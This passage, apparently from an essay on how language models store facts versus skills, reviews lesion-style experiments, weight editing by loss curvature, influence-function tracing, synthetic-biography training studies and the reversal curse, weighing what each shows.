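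The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation can't serve as a general principle for discovering how the mind is built, though particular cases can still count against particular theories. For a language model, a double dissociation between facts and skills would show that they rely on some of the weights to different degrees, but not that the model has a store for facts and a separate unit for skills. Unlike with patients, a researcher can damage the same model many times and compare each result with the effect of random damage of equal size.

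### Why irregular words are lost first

Bullinaria and Chater had damaged simpler networks, with one hidden layer, that had learned a mixture of regular and irregular items. They found that damage could remove the irregular items and spare the regular ones, but not the reverse. (Bullinaria thinks the conflict with Plaut is mostly about terminology.)

Regular words survive more damage than irregular ones because of how words affect one another during training. Bullinaria gave a partly trained reading network extra practice on single words to see how its pronunciation of "tint" changed. Practice on "dint" improved it, because both words have the same short vowel. Practice on "pint" made it worse, and practice on "comb" had little effect. Regular words therefore strengthen one another, while practice on them interferes with learning their irregular neighbours. As a result, the network also learns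 regular words sooner and more accurately.

If an irregular word is common enough, the extra training on it can offset this disadvantage. Bullinaria shows that when word frequency also varies, general damage to a single undivided network can produce a true double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones.

Facts are like irregular words, because knowing other countries' capitals doesn't help with France's. If language models behave like these small networks, damage should remove obscure facts first and spare well-known ones, such as the capital of France, and a rarely used skill might be as fragile as an obscure fact.

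### Curvature as a measure of sharing

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire came close to testing this in a language model. They chose what to remove based on how widely the model uses it.

Their measure starts from the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts text. Training ends near the bottom of a valley, where almost any change to the weights raises the loss. The curvature in a given direction describes how steeply the valley rises there. A direction here is a change to many weights in fixed proportions, such as raising both weights of a two-weight network by the same amount. If *h* is the curvature and *d* the distance moved, the loss rises by about

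½ · h · d²

Moving the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in a direction with a curvature of 100, but by only 0.005 in a direction with a curvature of 1. The weights can therefore change in a flat (low-curvature) direction without raising the loss much.

Merullo and colleagues argue that memorized material lies in the flatter directions of the loss when the curvature is averaged over many examples. For a single memorized example, however, earlier research had found that the loss is sharply curved, because the model depends on an exact match that a small change to the right weights destroys.

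Suppose there are 1,000 passages of text. All of them use one direction, each with a curvature of 1, so its average curvature is also 1. A second direction matters only to one memorized passage, for which its curvature is 100. Its average is 100/1,000, or 0.1. For that one passage it is a hundred times as steep as the shared direction, but on average it is ten times as flat. (Merullo and colleagues write that such private directions largely cancel out. The curvatures they measure are never negative, though, so it would be more accurate to say that averaging dilutes them.)

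Calculating every curvature exactly is impractical. A matrix with a million weights has a trillion pairs of weights, and the exact calculation needs a number for each pair. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each token, a matrix receives an input vector *a*, and the training procedure can calculate a second vector *g*, which measures how much each number in the matrix's output affects the loss. Now take a component uvᵀ, the same kind of grid that stores one pair in an associative memory. It responds to inputs along *v* and writes its output along *u*. Its average curvature is the left-hand side of

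average of (u · g)²(v · a)² ≈ average of (u · g)² × average of (v · a)²

and K-FAC uses the right-hand side, which needs only two tables of manageable size. A component gets a high score if inputs often point along *v* and if changes along *u* often matter to the prediction. So the score measures how much the model uses that component across the sampled text.

### Removing the flat directions

The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, a model with 32 layers whose training text is public. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on about 20 million tokens of similar text. In each of layers 23, 24 and 25, they split two of the MLP's weight matrices into components and ranked these by curvature. They kept the top components that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They left the other layers unchanged.

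The researchers also tried the method on an image classifier, where it is clearer what the network has memorized. They trained it on photographs and gave 10% of them random labels, which it could learn only by rote. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of these photographs and the true label for 10.5%. After the researchers removed flat directions from the first and last MLPs, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had evidently learned to recognize what was in most of the mislabelled photographs, but the memorized labels had been overriding this. The small network that learned modular addition also had a memorized table and a general rule at the same time.

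For the language model, they collected passages from the training text that it could recite. Given 64 tokens, it had to continue with exactly the next 48. They also tested it on the endings of historical quotations. The edit reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% for the passages and 16.1% for the quotations. Then they tested other abilities:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
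|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The most informative comparison uses a single set of trivia questions, TriviaQA. The model's score fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when it had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it also received the relevant Wikipedia page. Because the questions were the same, their wording and a general decline in understanding don't easily explain the larger loss. The difference suggests that recalling facts depends more on the flat directions than reading them off a page does.

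The losses in mathematics were surprisingly specific. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same explanation, correctly working out 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then writing 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the total as 260, and the edited one gave 220. Merullo and colleagues note that not every pair of answers was this similar. Editing lowered the model's score on the whole set from 67.5% to 44.7%. On a harder exam covering many subjects, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

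Some scores for logic rose, but this is weak evidence that the edit improved reasoning. It is safer to conclude that the edit did little harm to logic. The score for evaluating expressions such as "False or not (True) and False" went from 76.4% to 81.2%. All the scores on this test are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests 250 questions, so the gain is about 12 more right answers. Merullo and colleagues print one of the corrected answers, and its reasoning is wrong. The edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true. It also evaluates the "or" before the "and", just after writing the opposite rule. Its final answer is still right because its last step joins the first result to "False" with "and", which gives "False" whatever that result is.

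### Common facts and rare facts

The edit didn't affect all facts equally. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 types of fact. The model's accuracy changed by only a few points on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers, but the model lost 78% of its original accuracy on companies' chief executives. They conclude that the model loses rare facts more easily than common ones.

The ranking behind this conclusion is rough. It orders the relations by how readily a model learns a simple linear rule for them, which correlates with frequency but isn't the same thing. It also comes from an earlier OLMo model, which had different training data. Chief executives also change, so a model may have learned several conflicting answers for one company.

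The model's continuations of well-known phrases show the same pattern. After the edit, it still completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and could continue the opening words of the United States Constitution. But it added "London" to the Dursleys' address in the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, and after "Double, double toil and trouble" it repeated "toil and trouble". So even word-for-word memory can survive the edit, perhaps if the text occurs often enough in training. These are only a few examples, but they fit what Bullinaria found for common irregular words.

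This is hard to reconcile with a difference in kind between facts and skills. The capital of France is clearly a fact, yet the model could still recall it after damage that removed the names of chief executives. If the weights for "Paris" matter to many passages in the sample, they count as shared. A fact can therefore resemble a skill on the sharing test but lack a skill's reach, since knowing "Paris" doesn't help the model name any other capital.

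### Why sums fell along with facts

Arithmetic is a skill by the reach test, so its place next to facts in the order of decline is the most unexpected result. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized many of the sums, or it may calculate them with narrow, specialized directions that other tasks don't need. They also measured how strongly different inputs activated the components. Simple sums relied more on the flat directions than ordinary text did, and questions that came with their sources relied on them much less than memorized passages did. These measurements match the order of decline, but they don't show which explanation is right.

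A third possibility is that the sample made arithmetic look less shared than it is. Curvature here is an average over ordinary training text. If every sum used a certain direction but only one token in a thousand belonged to a sum, that direction would look as flat on average as one used for only a few memorized passages, even though it could help with tens of thousands of different sums. The measure therefore depends on both how many different inputs use a direction and how often those inputs occur. Measuring curvature on text full of sums would help separate the two. If the directions for arithmetic became steep while those for facts about chief executives stayed flat, the model would be sharing weights among sums in a way that it doesn't among those facts.

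The choice of layers may also have exposed arithmetic to more damage. In Llama3-8B, which also has 32 layers, Nikankin and colleagues found that the MLPs begin to raise the score of the right answer at about layer 16. If OLMo-2 is similar, layers 23 to 25 are in the middle of the layers that do arithmetic. These layers are also well past those where a model usually looks up a name, so much of OLMo-2's factual memory could have survived the edit. Merullo and colleagues chose them by testing where editing suppressed recitation best. Editing earlier layers might have damaged factual recall more and arithmetic less.

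The damage may hurt arithmetic more than logic only because arithmetic is easier to disrupt. A sum needs one exact number, and a slight disturbance is enough to turn 260 into 220, while a multiple-choice question about logic leaves more room for error. All the results in the table come from one kind of damage, so they are single dissociations. They would be more convincing alongside damage that harmed logic and spared facts and sums. The activation measurements partly answer this objection, because they indicate that the tasks use the flat directions to different degrees.

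Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why some tasks are more sensitive. A flat direction might be part of a precise, sophisticated mechanism, such as the circular one that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, rather than a store of memorized answers. K-FAC is also approximate, and its estimates for the flattest directions may be numerically unstable. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased any memories, since suppressed text tends to return after further training.

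### The cost depends on the method

Removing the flat directions also made the model somewhat worse at ordinary text, raising its perplexity by 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84. Comparing the edit with an earlier method, BalancedSubnet, can help show whether recitation can be suppressed without the losses in facts and sums. BalancedSubnet learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model fails on a list of memorized passages but still does well on other text.

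| | Original | Flat directions removed | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| School word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |

BalancedSubnet suppressed nearly as many of the training passages and harmed factual recall and arithmetic much less. A model can therefore stop reciting most of these passages without losing a third of its mathematical ability. But BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations intact, and it may not have removed the training passages either. Given the start of a memorized passage, the edited model often repeated the word "measure", which looks more like a learned reaction to familiar text than a gap in memory.

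Curvature may not be essential either. Merullo and colleagues also tried a standard way of simplifying matrices that keeps the largest components and ignores the loss. In the 7B model, this left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, about the same as removing flat directions. In a smaller model, it was clearly worse on the quotations. They report scores for facts and arithmetic only for the other two methods, so it is unclear whether the simpler one would have produced the same ranking of abilities.

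The detailed scores contain a double dissociation, which the paper does not discuss. Removing flat directions cut the score for multistep arithmetic from 29.2% to 11.6% but barely changed the score for judging whether sentences about sports are plausible (84.0% to 83.2%). BalancedSubnet had the opposite effect, lowering the arithmetic score only to 27.2% but the sports score to 66.4%. This does not show that the model has separate modules for arithmetic and sports, because the two methods do different kinds of damage, and BalancedSubnet sometimes makes the model produce nonsense, which could lower its score on a task it can still do.

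### A claim of separate circuits

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) claims a double dissociation between recalling facts and reasoning. It compares questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with questions that require inference. One inference question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Others are puzzles from linguistics competitions. In one of these, the model is shown that "Ofi'at shoha" is Chickasaw for "The dog stinks" and has to use other examples to work out how to say "The cat stinks".

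For each question, they recorded the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. They looked for layers, attention heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two kinds of question. Then they switched off the parts that seemed to specialize in one kind and tested both:

| Parts switched off | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
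| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

This is the right kind of experiment, and it includes a random-damage control, which studies of patients lack. If the results held up, they would be better evidence of separation than those of Merullo and colleagues, because each kind of damage harms an ability that the other leaves intact.

However, the dataset contains only 60 prompts, 30 of each kind. Each prompt accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so a 15-point drop means four or five more wrong answers. The researchers also seem to have used the same few prompts to choose which parts to damage and to test the effects. If so, we should expect some selective harm. Parts picked because they respond to recall questions will tend to matter for those questions, even in a network like Plaut's, which has no module for either kind of item.

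The paper also contradicts itself about which models it tested. The abstract reports a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but according to the methods section, all the analysis used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as future work.

The detailed results also don't fit the paper's main description, in which early and middle layers handle recall and deep layers handle reasoning. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0. The layers that consistently specialized in recall were 3 to 6, 8 to 15, 17, 19 and 25, and those that specialized in reasoning were 1, 2 and 18. Two of the three reasoning layers come before every recall layer, and one recall layer is third from last.

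Layers 1 and 2 may be responding to the form of the question. The paper describes the two sets of prompts as equal in length, but its example of a recall question has six words and the matching reasoning question has 17. The puzzles are even longer and contain words from an unfamiliar language. About three quarters of the attention heads behaved differently on the two sets, as one would expect if the prompts differed in many ways. The reasoning question about Paris is also a poor test of reasoning, because a model that remembers that Paris is in Europe will get it right.

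### Benchmarks between retrieval and reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, used far more questions but did not damage the models. In their view, most tasks need both retrieval and reasoning, and tasks lie on a continuum between the two. Retrieval means recalling information largely unchanged, and reasoning means deriving something new through steps such as comparison or calculation. By these definitions, they classed eight of 24 benchmarks as mainly about knowledge and the other 16 as mainly about reasoning. They then looked for signs of the continuum inside the models.

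For one measure, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each question without letting it answer. At the last token, they recorded the share of values in each layer's output that were close to zero. The benchmarks formed a smooth progression on this measure, but it did not run from retrieval to reasoning. LogiQA, a test of logic, was near one end with TruthfulQA, which they class as a test of knowledge. The mathematical benchmarks were in the middle. Two science and medical tests were at the other end, along with two tests of common sense, which count as reasoning.

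Much of this order depended on how the questions ended. When Wang and colleagues added the word "Answer:" to every prompt, the benchmarks became more alike and their order changed considerably (the rank correlation with the old order was 0.37). The early layers showed no significant difference between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with or without the added word, so the researchers draw no conclusion about knowledge and reasoning from this measure. Their control also suggests a problem for Fartale and colleagues, who used the same model and also measured at the last token.

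A second measure separated the two groups better. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the right option of a multiple-choice question from the model's internal state just before it answered. They tested it on two knowledge benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks, against a baseline of always choosing the most common option. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the classifier's best accuracy beat this baseline by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, by 22 on a set of biomedical questions, by 18 on logic and by 11 on mathematics. In Llama and OLMo models, its accuracy on logic and mathematics was close to the baseline. The gap between knowledge and reasoning remained when all four benchmarks used the same prompt template.

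This would make sense if a model can retrieve a fact in one pass through its layers but has to write out the steps of a mathematical problem. The models' scores partly support this. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average reasoning score of 14 of the 16, but made no significant difference to their knowledge scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 38.6% to 83.3% on the mathematics benchmark and stayed at about 94% on SciQ.

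These word problems differ from the additions that Nikankin and colleagues studied, which a model can complete in one pass. A word problem contains several calculations, and each depends on the one before. The number of steps may therefore reflect how complex a question is, whatever mix of facts and skills it needs. For example, naming the birthplace of a particular book's author also takes two steps, and both are recall. Difficulty matters too, because if a model reaches the answer only by writing out its reasoning, no classifier can find that answer beforehand.

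All of this evidence is correlational, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They did not switch off layers or replace activations, and the benchmarks also differ in wording and in how closely the wrong options resemble the right one. The classifier can show that the answer to a science question can be read from the model's internal state. Showing that the model uses this information would require changing that part of the state and checking whether the model's answer changes.

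## What training experiments show about how facts and skills are learned

Experiments on a finished model can't show how training produced its abilities. A model can learn where a small company has its headquarters only from text about that company, while almost any worked sum can help it learn to add. If facts and skills are different kinds of knowledge, each factual answer should depend on a few documents specific to that fact, and calculations of the same type should depend largely on the same documents.

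### Tracing an answer back to its training text

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical questions, which it worked through in writing. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations.

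The direct way to measure a document's effect on an answer would be to train the model again without that document, which is impractical for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ d

For every weight, *d* lists how a small increase would change the log-probability of the document, and *g* lists the same for the answer. The influence is positive if the same changes to the weights would make both the document and the answer more likely. Dividing by H, the curvature of the loss, gives more importance to flat directions, where one document can move the weights further because doing so hardly changes the loss on other text. H is far too large to calculate, so Ruis and colleagues used a refinement of K-FAC, the approximation that Merullo and colleagues used when they removed flat directions.

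They first checked the method on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 2,000 questions that the method rated most influential. The resulting model scored 38%, compared with 57% when they left out 2,000 random questions. For the main experiment, they ranked 5 million documents of 512 tokens each by their influence on every answer.

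### Documents that help with one question or many

If the same documents help a model answer two questions, the documents' influence scores for those questions should be correlated. Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores for every pair of questions. In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual questions. The table shows how many pairs of each type had a higher correlation than any question of that type had with an unrelated question.

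| Type of question | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 5 of 780 pairs | 0 of 780 pairs |
| Slopes | 120 of 190 | 138 of 190 |
| Two-step sums | 84 of 190 | not tested |
| Linear equations | not tested | 34 of 190 |

The content of the documents fits this pattern. The 100 most influential documents for a slope question usually included one that gave the method as a formula or as computer code. A page of exercises on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 two-step sums. By contrast, a pest-control company's page about houseflies ranked sixth for the question of what a housefly larva is called and was not in the top ten for any other question.

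The researchers also looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents. They found answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For mathematics, they found answers to two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's, even though they allowed the steps of an answer to appear in different documents.

The sample did contain answers to individual steps, but mostly further down the rankings. Of 43 documents with such an answer for the smaller model, nine were in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of 73 documents that answered a factual question. Both shares are probably too high, because the researchers searched the top of the rankings more thoroughly than the rest. Documents that mentioned the height of Mount Everest ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh for the question about it, even though the height is common knowledge.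 This counts against the objection that "7 − 4 = 3" appears in so many documents that no single one matters, even if the model has memorized it.

### Shared method or shared wording

The high correlations don't all come from a shared method. Two slope questions whose written solutions differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while another pair with the same answer but slightly different layouts had a correlation of 0.55. Two factual questions, about the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva, had a correlation of 0.63 in the smaller model. These questions share no method, but both answers were short sentences of the same form that ended in a quoted word.

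Ruis and colleagues tried to rule out such similarities with control questions that needed no calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" This question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the smaller model's real slope questions, although its answer also explained how to find a slope. A shared topic and a few standard phrases therefore aren't enough to produce a high correlation. But that answer contained no worked calculation, and the researchers note that the numbers in an answer seem to contribute little to the correlation. The correlation therefore seems to reflect how the model sets out the method more than how it subtracts or divides. For linear equations, the researchers conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation.

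Influence scores are also uncertain for more general reasons. Ruis and colleagues covered only part of the training data, considered only the MLP weights and ignored the later fine-tuning. If calculation depended on rare documents, their sample could have missed those documents, although the researchers think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics. The two models' influence scores for the same question had an average correlation of 0.02. The researchers take this as evidence that the larger model uses the data differently, but it could also mean that the scores are unreliable.

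*Under the Influence* (2026) cites earlier findings that influence scores mostly follow surface structure and have difficulty recovering facts. The first finding weakens the evidence for a shared method, while the second makes it more impressive that so many factual answers appeared near the top. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single way of tracing answers to training data may give an incomplete picture. Checking the estimates by retraining takes a lot of computing time, even for a narrow question. It took about 5,700 GPU hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar.

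### Reciting a biography without being able to use it

Researchers can avoid this guesswork by inventing the facts, since they then control every sentence the model reads about those facts. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with the details in a fixed order. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

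After training on one biography per person, a model could predict the first token of each detail in the biographies more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Making the model larger, training it longer or changing the fine-tuning settings didn't solve the problem. Changing the biographies did:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
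|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five in different words, with the details in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, rather than from the person's name alone. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right as soon as the person's name had appeared.

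The first model resembles the imaginary network that stores sentences, and the second resembles the one that stores facts. Completing a sentence is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored the fact in a form it can use elsewhere.

Mixing questions into the original training can also make facts usable, even without varied wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though the training data had only one biography per person. The model first learned the answers to the training questions and then gradually connected them with the biographies.

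Another experiment shows that a model's ability to use facts about some people can carry over to facts about others. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The celebrities' biographies contained no information about the original people. The model had learned a way of connecting details to names from the celebrities, and it worked for the original people too.

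By the reach test, this is a skill, though a fairly narrow one. When ordinary text from Wikipedia and books replaced the celebrity data, the model's English improved, but it still had trouble answering questions about the original people.

### The plateau before the first fact

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied when this skill develops. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million weights on similar biographies, using new combinations of sentences each time. They tested its knowledge of a person with wordings it had never seen for that person, so it could not succeed by recitation.

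The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned which answers were common, for example which cities people tend to come from. Its performance then stayed for a long time at the level an ideal model would reach using these frequencies but no information about any individual. It began to learn who came from where only after this plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Nichani and colleagues had found a similar sequence in their simplified model, which learned the possible answers to each relation before it used the subject.

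During the plateau, the model's performance didn't change, but it attended more and more to the person's name when predicting a detail. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether this shift affected learning by saving one model's attention patterns at various stages and imposing them on a second model as it trained from scratch. The later in the plateau the patterns came from, the faster the second model learned, and with patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau.

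The researchers explain this by how training assigns errors. When the model predicts the wrong employer for James Frida Zhu, for example, training changes the weights that contributed to the prediction. If the model is not yet attending to the name, the error signal reaches mostly irrelevant words, and the MLPs that process the name learn little from it. The earliest attention patterns were even worse than an untrained model's, because they had come to favour the words for the type of detail ("works for") over the name.

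They also consider a statistical explanation, that the model has to see several biographies of one person before it can tell that the details belong to that person. This would explain why the plateau is longer when there are more people. But the second model had no plateau once it had the right attention patterns, so seeing too few biographies of each person can't fully explain the plateau. The two explanations could both be right if the model needs repeated biographies to develop those attention patterns.

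Learning about a few people can also help the model learn about many, which fits the result with the celebrities. The plateau became shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Training on a small group first and then on everyone left the model knowing more at the end, especially when there were many people to learn about.

To recall a fact about a person from their name, the model therefore needs two things, which it learns at different times. One is a mechanism for getting from a name to an answer, which it uses for everyone. The other is an association specific to that person, such as the one between James Frida Zhu and his employer. This gives some support to Ryle's view that knowing-that depends on knowing-how, at least for this kind of network. It also explains how researchers can find a shared mechanism behind every recalled fact without showing that the facts themselves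 are skills.

The shape of the learning curve doesn't distinguish facts from skills, though. The network that learned modular addition had a similar plateau on new sums, but it memorized a table before learning the general method, whereas the models trained on biographies learned the general part first. Zucchet and colleagues also mention that models learning arithmetic have plateaus, and that these are shorter when training examples repeat.

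### Losing the facts but keeping the route

The two parts also respond differently to further training. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns changed very little. The researchers reproduced the main effects in a small MLP without attention, which suggests that the new associations were corrupting the old ones in the MLPs' associative memory. Mixing in biographies of the old people helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

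The same fine-tuning damaged one part and largely spared the other, which is better evidence that the parts are separate than the order in which the model learned them. But Zucchet and colleagues tested only recall, not skills in general, so their result does not show whether a model's grammar or arithmetic would have survived the same fine-tuning. Stable attention patterns also don't prove that the whole route still works, since the early MLPs may be part of it.

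Before the model begins to learn about individuals, it gives the common answers about as often as they occur. As soon as it begins, it also starts giving confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data, though it is less confident than about people it has learned about. The skill of recall therefore produces a suitable kind of answer for any name, but the answer is reliable only if the model has learned about that person.

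A model can also learn useful procedures before it learns any facts about the world. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trains models first on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. It reports that the first stage improves the later training and that what the models learn from it complements what they learn from ordinary data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that which abilities improve depends on the kind of sequence.

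These results show that learning procedures can transfer to other learning, but they don't compare facts and procedures under the same conditions. A fairer comparison would train one model on new facts and new procedures in the same run, with the same number of examples of each. Researchers could then measure how many examples the model needed to learn each kind, whether learning one fact or procedure made the next easier to learn, and how much of each kind the model retained after later training.

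### From "A is B" to "B is A"

Even a fact that a model can recall in many wordings may be available in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 celebrities, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each statement appeared in 30 different wordings. The researchers then asked for the missing half in new wordings:

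| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a model that had learned that Daphne Barrington directed a film was asked who directed it, her name was no more probable than another celebrity's. Berglund and colleagues found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, which covered four sizes of GPT-3. They also report that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models they trained from scratch.

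The same problem seems to occur with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have later trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. But the original Llama models, which had no such later training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

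The models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. Given "A is B", GPT-4 easily infers "B is A". It can't apply this skill to a fact stored in its weights as "A is B", because a question about B doesn't bring the fact up. This shows that a model's skills do not automatically extend to everything it has stored.

### What a one-way fact is evidence of

The reversal curse fits the idea that a model's knowledge is a disposition to produce B when given A. That disposition implies nothing about what the model will do when given B. A database row, by contrast, contains both the film and the director, and a program can search either column. If the model stored facts this way and could search them freely, the order of the words in training shouldn't matter.

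But not every store of facts allows both kinds of search. A printed telephone directory contains facts, but it lists numbers by name, so someone who has only a number must read from the beginning to find out whose it is. A computer program can have a similar table, where it can look up a value directly from its key but must search the entries to find a key from its value. A language model can't read through all its stored pairs before answering, so a one-way table in its weights would produce the same failures that Berglund and colleagues observed.

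An associative memory is a table of this kind. Take the grid that stores only France and Paris, with both rows equal to (1, 0). Multiplying it by the key for France, (1, 0), gives the vector for Paris, (1, 1). Getting from Paris back to France requires swapping the grid's rows and columns, which gives the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying the new grid by the vector for Paris gives (2, 0), which is the key for France at twice its length. So the original grid contains enough information for both directions, but a transformer never swaps the rows and columns of its matrices while it processes a prompt.

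This suggests that the fact may be in the weights even when the model can't answer the reversed question. It is also consistent with Meng and colleagues' edits, which worked in only one direction. The reversal curse is therefore evidence that the model can't be searched freely like a database, but it doesn't settle whether the model stores facts.

The one-way effect does not separate facts from skills either. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained the original Llama models on instructions about how to answer particular questions. When an instruction gave the question before the answer, the models followed it more than 80% of the time. When it gave the answer first, as in "Answer with this when you see that question", they succeeded less than 7% of the time, probably by chance. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, although Berglund and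 colleagues know of no human case as extreme as the models' failure.

### Causes and remedies

The cause is probably the way these models are trained. When the training text says that Daphne Barrington directed a film, the model is rewarded for predicting the film from her name, but not for predicting her name from the film. The update may therefore add information about the film to the model's representation of her name without helping it recall her name from the film. Berglund and colleagues offer this explanation only as a sketch. It agrees with an influence study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, in which training examples affected an answer much more when they presented the two parts of the fact in the same order.

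If this explanation is right, a different training objective should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps using the text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. Fine-tuning Llama with a new method, BICO, raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This also greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

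These remedies give the model practice in predicting the earlier part of a statement from the later part, so they seem to add a second link, from description to name, rather than make the first link work both ways. Training a model to fill in gaps is not a general solution either. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model similar to BERT on their biography dataset, and it failed on most questions unless the answer was a single word or a few independent words, as in a birth date. For a birth city such as "Bellevue, WA", the easiest way to fill in one half was to use the other half, so the model learned the link between the halves instead of the link to the person.

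Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a further set of facts in both orders, hoping it would learn that statements of this kind are reversible. It still couldn't reverse the other facts, even when they enlarged the training set more than tenfold. By contrast, varied biographies of some people had helped a model recall details about others. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3 learned its new facts only in fine-tuning, whereas the biography models learned theirs from the start.
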